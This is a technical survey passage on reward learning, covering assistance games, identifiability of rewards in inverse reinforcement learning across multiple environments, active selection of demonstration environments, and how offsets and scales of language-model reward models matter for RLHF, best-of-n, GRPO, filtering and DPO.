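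An assistive agent can put off a question until the answer bears on a choice. A household robot that tried to learn Alice's whole reward function might sensibly ask when she likes to eat dinner, but it might also ask what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Shah points out that the answers are all facts about her reward. The last question is a waste of time because no aliens are expected, and a separate learning module has no access to that prediction. An assistive robot can use the prediction to postpone the question unless their arrival becomes likely.

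An assistant can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can infer what she wants and fetch the mixing bowl. Chajewska, Lindner and Ellis, each with colleagues, choose queries for what they reveal about a decision fixed in advance. In the assistance framework, the decision changes from hour to hour, and so does the relevant part of the reward.

Waiting also has risks, so the robot should ask earlier if its next step cannot be undone or Alice is about to board a plane. An optimal agent would take this into account, provided its model of the world includes the plane. The argument applies only to optimal agents. Shah says on TalkRL that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to compute it.

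Computing it is extremely hard because the agent has to plan for every possible sequence of events and answers. The human may also adapt her behaviour to teach the agent, so each side's best strategy depends on the other's. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that the general problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance of it in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

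### Easier versions of the problem

The problem is easier if the human follows a fixed rule for answering. It then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here the person's reward. Solving it exactly is usually still infeasible, but good approximations exist. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, an early paper on questioning people about their preferences, gives another reason to plan this way, since even relevant information can be safely ignored if the burden of getting it outweighs the improvement to the decision.

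Freedman and colleagues apply the idea to a system that can consult several people. At each step it either acts, without seeing the reward, or takes a penalty to have someone compare two items. In their main example, the system recommends conferences to a doctoral student. It doesn't know that application, benchmark and theory papers are worth 8, 5 and 1 to her, but it can ask three professors. The first answers at random, the second nearly at random, and the third almost always correctly.

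With these values, the best conference offers mostly application papers and averages 6.6, while one with mostly benchmark papers averages 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the second conference would be better. The three types rank the same either way, so, as in the coin-toss example, only how often a professor makes mistakes can distinguish the two cases. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a noisy teacher can be the more informative one. But their own example takes this too far, because the second professor chooses almost at random, preferring application to benchmark papers with a probability of 50.7 per cent if application papers are worth 8 and 50.2 per cent if they are worth 6. Telling these apart with 95 per cent reliability would take over 100,000 answers. It would take only about two dozen from a professor with a moderate error rate, who picked the better type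 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

They ran their planner for 1,000 steps on each of 20 such problems. It earned more than systems that explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking, and it estimated the relevance scores more accurately. But the other systems had to rely on the second professor, while the planner could ask the third. When the professor was chosen at random, the planner recommended all three conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to choose whom to ask than that it helps to choose when to ask.

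In a second application, the system chose between COVID-19 vaccines and could pay for tests of varying accuracy. Of the methods compared, only the planner both identified the most effective vaccine and reduced infections during the trial. A system that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more because it avoided the cost of testing, but it learned nothing about which vaccine to use afterwards. Whether the tests were worth their cost therefore depends on how many people will need vaccinating after the trial.

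Other recent work takes on the full problem or replaces exact planning with training. *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims to solve assistance games at a larger scale. It argues that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, whereas autocomplete tools such as Copilot predict them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated interactions in which the assistant sees only what the human does. It measures success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight, so the assistant doesn't have to recover everything the human knows. *ADAPT* (2025) trains language models to ask open-ended questions during a household-style planning task and to adjust the rest of the task to the answers. The model has to learn from training which questions tend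 to help, rather than calculate each question's value, so it can ask about things that nobody listed in advance as features of the reward.

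## Learning one reward for several known environments

Most of the methods described so far learn a reward for the place where the agent will act. A household robot may have to use one reward in several places, and a different part of the reward can matter in each. Suppose the person owns three houses. The first is the one already described. In the other two, the walls are arranged differently and the robot can reach the pear. The cherry lies on every route.

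| House | Choice | Difference that decides it | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple or corn | apple − corn | 0.2 |
| 2 | pear or corn | pear − corn | 1.0 |
| 3 | pear or apple | pear − apple | 0.8 |

The robot needs the sign of one difference for the first house and the signs of three differences for all three houses. Only the cherry's value still has no effect on the robot's choices, and it would start to matter in a fourth house where one route missed the cherry. Under the test that Skalse and colleagues propose, the reward is now used to produce a list of best routes, one for each house. This use tolerates an ambiguity in the reward only if the ambiguity doesn't change the best route in any house.

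More houses can also require a different kind of data. The third difference is the second minus the first, so a robot that knows the sizes of the first two can calculate the third. But if the robot has only watched a perfect expert in houses 1 and 2, it knows that the apple and the pear are both worth more than the corn, without knowing which of them to fetch in house 3.

### A reward that works in only one house

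The table assumes that the person's reward comes from the food, but a learner that sees only her behaviour can't be sure of that. Suppose that in the first house a left turn leads to the apple and a right turn to the corn, and the learner infers from her noisy choices that left is better by 0.2. She might value the apple at 0.7 and the corn at 0.5, or she might value a left turn at 0.2 and not care what she eats. If the apple and the corn change places, a robot using the first reward turns right to the apple. A robot using the second turns left to the corn, with a regret of 0.2 if the first reward is the true one.

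The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with potentials of 0.7 at the apple and 0.5 at both the corn and the start. Shaping would be harmless here if the learner assigned the 0.2 to the step from the start to the apple. But many learners store one number for each state and action, so they assign the 0.2 to the left turn. That number depends on where a left turn leads in the first house, so it is wrong once the layout changes.

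Letting the reward depend on the state entered avoids this mistake but allows a worse one. Skalse and colleagues prove that data which fix only the expected reward of each action under the training dynamics may leave the expected rewards in a new environment undetermined. For any true reward, any training and new dynamics, and any table with one number for each state and action, some other reward has the same expected values as the true one under the training dynamics, but its expected values under the new dynamics match the table wherever the two dynamics differ.

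The tree that drops an apple half the time shows how this works. A reward of $x$ for an apple and $1-x$ for nothing averages 0.5 whatever $x$ is. In a new orchard the apple falls 60 per cent of the time, and shaking the tree is worth

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.$$

If she values an apple at 1 and getting nothing at 0, this is 0.6. With $x = 3$ it is 1, and with $x = -52$ it is −10. The result covers everything computable from a Q-function, including all three standard kinds of demonstrations.

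It assumes that rewards can be arbitrarily large. If they must lie between −10 and 10 and the chance of an apple rises only to 51 per cent, the value of shaking the tree stays between 0.31 and 0.69. It also assumes, as Skalse and colleagues themselves point out, that the reward depends on the state entered. Without that dependence, only the confusion about left turns remains. The research on learning from several environments concentrates on that confusion, using rewards that depend on the state alone or on the state and action.

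### What a second environment adds

Let $\ell$ be how much more a left turn is worth than a right turn, apart from where it leads, and let $d$ be the value of the apple minus that of the corn. The first house reveals only the sum of the two. If the learner also watches the person in a house where the apple and corn have changed places, it has two equations:

$$\ell + d = 0.2, \qquad \ell - d = -0.2.$$

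The solution is $\ell = 0$ and $d = 0.2$, so she cares about the food and not about turning left.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to let a learner choose such environments. For example, an experimenter can rebuild a mouse's maze, and a car maker can ask a driver to cross different terrain. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns the reward's units and zero point, and never affects behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when the expert's behaviour in an environment doesn't distinguish between two rewards, so observing the expert in other environments can remove it. If the learner can choose any dynamics on a fixed set of states, it can remove all experimental ambiguity with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If it must pick from a fixed list of environments,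 choosing the most informative one each time is close to optimal. Both results assume that the expert is perfect, that the learner can see the expert's whole policy, and that the reward depends only on the state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a noisy expert and rewards of the form $r(s,a)$. If a maximum-entropy expert follows the policy $\pi$, the rewards that explain her behaviour are exactly

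$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on acting randomly and $v$ is any function of the state. One environment therefore leaves one free number per state. A second expert with the same reward, but with other dynamics or another discount factor, gives a second formula for the same $r$, and the two have to agree. Under a condition on the two environments, they agree only if the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

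That condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test directly. They combine the equations of both environments in a matrix, with one unknown for each state in each environment. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (the number of independent equations in it) is $2|S|-1$. In 100 randomly generated tests with 18 states each, the rank was always 35, the required value.

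### Transfer without full identification

The test fails in many realistic environments, no matter how many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. Suppose the person enjoys rainy days. Nobody can make it rain, so the amount of rain is the same under every policy, and the learner can't infer from her behaviour how much she enjoys it. The robot doesn't need to know this, because rain, like the cherry, contributes equally to every policy.

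Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when the observed environments are enough for one particular new environment. They again answer by comparing ranks. Every reward that fits the experts in the first two environments gives an optimal policy in the third if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition is an exact test of whether the data identify the decision-relevant part of the reward for a listed environment.

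Rolland and colleagues tried it on a grid with 400 states where the wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, but experts in four environments with different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for any other distribution of wind. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification. Data from two levels of uncertainty about productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, was still enough for a third environment with a level of 0.6. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the data determined it exactly.

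### Counting mistakes

These tests require a list of environments, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) does not. In its setting, a person's reward in each task has a known part, which describes the task, and an unknown part $\theta$, which is the same in every task. For a car, the known part might reward parking, while $\theta$ covers courtesy toward other drivers.

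If the agent may design the tasks, it can measure $\theta$ quickly by comparing it with known rewards. In every state, it lets the demonstrator either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the known reward for staying is −0.3, her choice shows whether $\theta$ in that state is above or below 0.3. Each demonstration halves the interval of possible values for every state at once, so seven demonstrations locate all values between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are.

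The agent cannot usually design its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose them. For each task the agent proposes a policy. If it would lose no more than $\epsilon$, the person accepts it. Otherwise she counts a mistake and demonstrates what she would have done. The number of mistakes never exceeds the order of

$$d^2 \log(d/\epsilon),$$

where $d$ is the number of unknowns in the reward, whatever tasks the adversary picks and however many there are.

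The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward still possible, and proposes the best policy for the reward at its centre. When the agent makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true reward but no better under the reward at the centre. The true reward must therefore lie in a known half of the ellipsoid, and the agent continues with the smallest ellipsoid around that half. With ten unknowns, each mistake removes at least 4 per cent of the volume. No cut removes the rewards very close to the true one, so the volume cannot keep shrinking towards zero and the mistakes must end.

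The agent may never identify the reward. If an adversary sets the same task every day, the agent can't identify the reward, but it can keep copying the first demonstration. It learns a new fact about the reward only after making a bad proposal because it didn't know that fact. The drawback is that a person has to review the proposals. Amin and colleagues argue that a loss the person fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake, which is easier to accept for clumsy parking than for damage that only shows up years later.

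### Environments that differ too little

The rank tests assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much can go wrong when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

Suppose the second house is almost a copy of the first. The left turn leads to the apple and the right turn to the corn 95 per cent of the time, and each leads to the other food the rest of the time. Her behaviour there satisfies $\ell + 0.9d = 0.18$. Together with $\ell + d = 0.2$, this still has a single solution. But if the learner measures 0.20 in the second house instead of 0.18, it concludes that $d = 0$ and that she simply likes turning left. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would need more than 100,000 of her choices to distinguish 0.18 from 0.20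 with 95 per cent reliability. In the house where the food has changed places, it would need only about 270 to distinguish −0.2 from 0.2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an extreme case with two states, one of which the expert prefers. In the first environment her actions have no effect, and in the second they have almost none. The reverse of her true reward explains her behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The two environments satisfy the rank test as long as her actions in the second have any effect. Yet an agent that plans with the reversed reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter.

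Instead of a yes-or-no test, they measure the angle between the reward changes that go undetected in one environment and those that go undetected in the other. In the house example we can draw these as lines in the plane of $\ell$ and $d$. The lines for the original and the swapped house are at right angles, while those for the original and its near copy are 3 degrees apart. In higher dimensions there are several such angles, called principal angles. The first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward goes undetected everywhere, so the second, $\theta$, is the one that counts. If each expert comes within $\hat\epsilon$ of the optimum under the learned reward, an agent that plans with this reward loses at most

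$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions, where $c$ depends on the experts' noise and the environments. With everything else equal, an angle of 3 degrees makes this guarantee about 700 times weaker than a right angle does.

They also prove a guarantee for demonstrations from a single environment. The learned reward works in a new environment if the undetected changes there point in nearly the same directions as those in the training environment, as measured by the largest principal angle. Part of the permitted loss grows with that angle, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part. A designer therefore wants training environments that differ greatly from one another if the robot may end up anywhere, but wants one similar to the destination if only one is available.

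The theorems assume an expert who takes every action some of the time and, whatever she does, reaches every state with at least some minimum frequency. Their constants are also very large. For a maximum-entropy expert with rewards of at most 1, a weight of 1 on acting randomly and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In the grid-world experiment, the experts faced winds from different directions, and stronger winds made the environments differ more. The learned rewards transferred better when the winds were stronger, as the theory predicts. The smallest data sets had 1,000 demonstrations per expert.

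### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations are usually hard to collect, while changing the environment may be easy. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight or friction of an object in minutes, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has a fixed list of environments. Before each demonstration, the learner chooses the environment in which the expert will perform. The aim is to learn a reward that minimizes the worst loss across the list.

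The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$, and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known level of noise. In each environment $P$, some changes in the weights leave the expert's behaviour the same, because they amount to shaping or concern states that nobody can reach. The directions perpendicular to these changes form the identifiable subspace of $P$, and demonstrations in $P$ give information only about the part of $\theta$ in this subspace. Combining the subspaces of all listed environments gives everything that the list can reveal about $\theta$.

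Some identifiable directions are much easier to learn than others. Villin and colleagues measure this by the curvature of the expert's best achievable value as the weights change, written $\mathcal{H}_P(\theta)$. For a single choice between two foods, the curvature in the direction of their difference is

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that she takes the first food and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 0.2, this is about 0.25. With a difference of 5 she almost never takes the worse food, and the curvature is 0.007. A small change in her tastes would visibly alter her choices in the first case but hardly at all in the second, so the learner needs about 37 times as many demonstrations to measure the larger difference equally well. Zero curvature means that no number of demonstrations will help.

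Curvatures add up over demonstrations. If $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the total after $k$ rounds, the information gain of an environment is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions $v$, of what it offers to what the learner already has:

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v}.$$

Suppose the learner has watched the person ten times in the original house and once in the swapped one. The original house then has a gain of 1/10 and the swapped house a gain of 1, so the learner should watch the person in the swapped house next.

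Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any listed environment is at most that environment's information gain times a factor shared by all the environments. The guarantee for the learned reward is therefore weakest in the environment where there is most left to learn, and information gain can be used both to choose the next demonstration and to bound the loss.

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

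1. In the warm-up phase, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the weights is good enough to give reliable curvatures.
2. In the active phase, it calculates the information gain of every environment from its current estimate, asks for a demonstration where the gain is largest, and estimates the weights again.

### What the guarantee covers

After $N$ demonstrations, and with the warm-up taking at most half of them, the worst loss over the list is with high probability at most of the order of

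$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of dimensions that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects randomness in the environments. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, since such a learner may spend most of its demonstrations in environments that have nothing new to offer.

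For an environment outside the list the bound has a second term:

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\, B^2.$$

$B$ is a limit on the size of the weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. This term does not contain $N$. If the pear is out of reach in every house on the list, the robot cannot learn from even a million demonstrations in those houses whether to fetch the pear in a house where it is within reach, and would need a different list to find out.

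The guarantee is far from practical. Its condition for ending the warm-up involves the fourth power of the demonstration length. With the settings Villin and colleagues used in their experiments, this condition requires more than ten million demonstrations before the active phase can begin. They describe it as conservative and instead gave the warm-up a third of the budget.

The bound also improves on cycling only if the list has more environments than identifiable dimensions. That was almost certainly not the case in the first set of tests, which had ten environments and 100 unknown weights. The practical case for active choice therefore depends largely on the experiments.

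### Results on unseen dynamics

The first tests used artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. When all ten environments on a list revealed the same information, the choice of environment made no difference, and methods that imitate the expert did about as well as those that learned a reward. As the environments grew more diverse, learning from only one of them performed worse by comparison.

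Villin and colleagues also tested each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In a uniformly diverse list, all environments differ from one another about equally, while an arbitrarily diverse list mixes similar environments with ones unlike the rest.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
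| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying the expert's actions, in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Environment design is an earlier method that selects the environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. GAIL and RIME are imitation methods, and RIME learns one policy meant to withstand changes in the dynamics.

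Active choice reduced the worst loss compared with cycling by 36 per cent on the arbitrarily diverse lists, but by only 9 per cent on the uniformly diverse ones, where it visited the environments about equally often. Cycling through a uniformly diverse list gave a quarter of the loss of active choice on an arbitrarily diverse one. The composition of the list therefore mattered more than the order of the questions, as expected if the second term of the bound dominates.

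In both columns, copying the expert's actions in one environment did better than learning a reward there. In these tests, the usual argument for rewards, that they transfer where copied behaviour does not, held only once the learner had seen several environments.

### Why an unsolvable maze can help

The second test used 100 mazes on a 7×7 grid with three goal cells, where the expert earns a reward for waiting. The mazes range from nearly empty grids to ones whose walls block every goal, and about a third are unsolvable. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst loss that cycling reached with 100, one from each maze. With a warm-up, active choice caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

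The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can reach a goal goes there and waits, so her behavior reveals little about the cells she never visits. If the walls block all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, a maximum-entropy expert wanders at random. From this the learner can infer that all the cells she can reach are worth the same, and can rule out explanations such as a liking for left turns or for the cells along her usual path. The curvature is also high in these mazes, because with no goal in reach even a slight preference would show in her movements.

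This inference depends on the model of the expert. A person in a maze with no route to the goal might search systematically, stand still or give up, and a learner that expected random wandering would wrongly infer preferences from any of these. Villin and colleagues allow for an expert whose behaviour fits a slightly different reward or noise level. Their guarantee then includes an error proportional to that expert's own loss, and more demonstrations don't remove this error. The theory doesn't cover a perfectly consistent expert, because her choices never show how close the options were in value.

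All the experts in these experiments were programs that followed the assumed model exactly. The environments were small enough to list every state. The method has to compute an optimal policy for each environment whenever it updates its estimate. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but they have not tested this.

Their experiments also suggest that the learner must see some demonstrations before it can choose mazes well. A version that picked all the mazes in advance did worse than cycling through them. But the warm-up didn't help in any test. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the loss rose steadily as the warm-up got longer, by roughly 15 per cent when the warm-up took a third of the budget.

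### One known destination

Sometimes a designer knows exactly where the agent will work but can't collect demonstrations there. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car meant for city streets that learns from drivers on a closed test track. The learner has demonstrations from the track, but for the streets it has only records of which actions lead to which states.

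The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward on the track, then plan with it for the streets. Any error in the estimate passes directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that the reward estimate can adjust to what matters on the streets. They prove that this cancels the direct effect of small errors in solving the track's equations, although limited records still cause errors in both procedures. Results from a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with this comparison.

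Unlike the method of Villin and colleagues, that of Hao and colleagues needs demonstrations that cover the states and actions a good policy will use in the destination environment. More importantly, the demonstrations come from only one source, and they leave one number per state undetermined. Hao and colleagues set these numbers by convention, as econometricians do, for example by fixing the reward of one action in each state at zero.

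In the first house, that convention gives the wrong reward. Eating is the only action available at the apple and at the corn, so the convention assigns it a reward of zero and attributes the whole gap of 0.2 to the left turn. A robot that plans with this reward takes the corn in the swapped house. Solving the equations jointly doesn't correct the error, because the estimate is already exact under the convention. The designer would have to know the food's value from another source or watch the person in a second house.

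## Reward models for language models: what each use depends on

Developers of language models also usually end up with a reward that has one undetermined number per state. Here the state is a prompt $x$, such as a user's question, and the action is a whole answer $y$. They train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and then use the scores to improve the language model, which is the policy.

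### One free number per prompt

The training data are comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and prefers one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. Developers adjust the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Now add any number $c(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$:

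$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

The loss doesn't change if a constant is added to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, however many comparisons people make. This is potential shaping in a task that ends after one action, where only the potential of the starting state remains.

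*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy under the usual training objective.

As with the robot's two routes, we can infer the size of the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt from how often people choose the worse one. If a judge always chose the same answer, the fitted gap would grow towards infinity, regardless of the answers' actual values.

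### Four uses of the same scores

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists training, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among the uses of reward models. These uses need different parts of the reward. Suppose a prompt has a worse and a better answer, with rewards (1, 2). Adding an offset of 10 gives the alternative reward (11, 12), and doubling the scale gives (2, 4).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train the language model to earn high scores without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version they started from. For each prompt they maximise

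$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the two distributions differ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

An offset multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels. The scale does not cancel, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the better answer's probability is

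$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{1}+e^{2}} = \frac{e^{12}}{e^{11}+e^{12}} = 0.73, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{e^{4}}{e^{2}+e^{4}} = 0.88.$$

Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting it into $J$ shows that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy, $\pi^*$, by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. If the true rewards are (1, 2) and the developer trains with (2, 4), which doubles the scale, the shortfall is 0.067. The developer can correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor on every prompt by tuning $\beta$, but not one that is wrong by different factors on different prompts.

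The reference model plays much the same role here as the walls in the food world. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million needs a reward almost 14 points higher than the model's usual answer to become equally likely, since $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. If its reward is far below that level, the exact value hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1.4 is enough, so weakening the penalty makes more of the reward relevant to the decision.

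In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. This involves no training. Any change to the reward that keeps the order of the answers to each prompt leaves the selection the same, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt. In the example, the better answer is selected whenever it is among the samples. For $n = 2$, this happens 75 per cent of the time under all three rewards.

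Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method from 2024, has the language model write a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The results stay the same if all the scores for a prompt are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number, even if these constants and multipliers differ between prompts. Other changes to the scores can affect training even when they keep the answers in the same order. For example, scores of 0, 0.3 and 1 become −1.03, −0.32 and 1.35, while 0, 0.7 and 1 become −1.35, 0.32 and 1.03. Training would make the middle answer less likely with the first set of scores and more likely with the second.

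Filtering applies one threshold to answers from many prompts, for example to select training data. With a threshold of 3, the developer keeps neither answer under (1, 2), both under (11, 12), and one under (2, 4).

| Use | Harmless changes for each prompt | (1, 2) | (11, 12) | (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised training: chance of the better answer | offset | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Best of two: chance of the better answer | anything that keeps the order | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
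| Group normalisation: scores used in training | offset and positive scale | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Threshold of 3: answers kept | neither offset nor scale | none | both | the better one |

Comparisons within prompts are therefore the wrong data for a filter. Its results depend on offsets that the comparisons do not determine, and that instead depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalises. Setting the offsets by convention does not help. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes them with a "calibration policy" whose choice does not affect the optimum. Another convention, making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero, would lead a filter to treat a prompt with only excellent answers like one with only terrible answers. The developer needs absolute ratings or comparisons across prompts.

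Practical recipes often mix uses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, maximises a public reward model's raw score minus a penalty that grows with the length of the answer. Adding a constant to the score is still harmless, but the score's scale now determines how much quality must improve to justify a longer answer. Normalising within a group afterwards would not remove this dependence on scale, because the score and the penalty have already been combined.

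### Training without a separate reward model

The same algebra allows developers to skip the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is an offset, so it cancels in every comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and trains the language model directly. In the example, (1, 2) and (11, 12) both lead to implicit rewards of −0.62 and 0.38, which still differ by 1 but do not depend on the undetermined number.

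With unlimited data and a network that can represent the best policy, this loses nothing that the comparisons contained, because anyone can compute the implicit reward from the two language models. Real networks have to generalise from limited data, and the two approaches generalise differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present experiments and theory indicating that implicit reward models rely more than explicit ones on superficial cues in the wording, and often generalise worse even to answers like those they were trained on. A developer who wants only a policy may accept this, but one who also wants to rerank new answers may need the explicit model.

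### Harmless at the optimum, harmful on the way

Training reaches the best policy only gradually, if at all, so a change to the reward can slow training even when it leaves the best policy the same. Adding the same offset to the reward of every answer to a prompt can do this. In its simplest form, policy-gradient training samples an answer and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 2. The step in favour of the better answer is 1 if the model samples that answer and −0.5 if it samples the other, which gives an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the steps to 6 and −5.5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.75, so the developer needs about 59 times as many samples to estimate the direction equally well. Subtracting the average score of other answers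 to the same prompt solves this problem, and most current methods do something similar.

Rewards that are too close together cause a different problem. With rewards of 1 and 1.01, the average step is only 0.0025. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers that the language model is likely to give:

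$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to give, while the inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher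 than all the rest. They prove that for best-of-$n$ sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, which they first put on a common scale. They used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Five learned rewards differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the language model's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward ranked answers the same way as the true reward but with smaller gaps between their scores. The table gives the properties of some of these rewards.

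| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

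The reward in the last row raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlations are due in large part to the choice of rewards, since there were only six and one was built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

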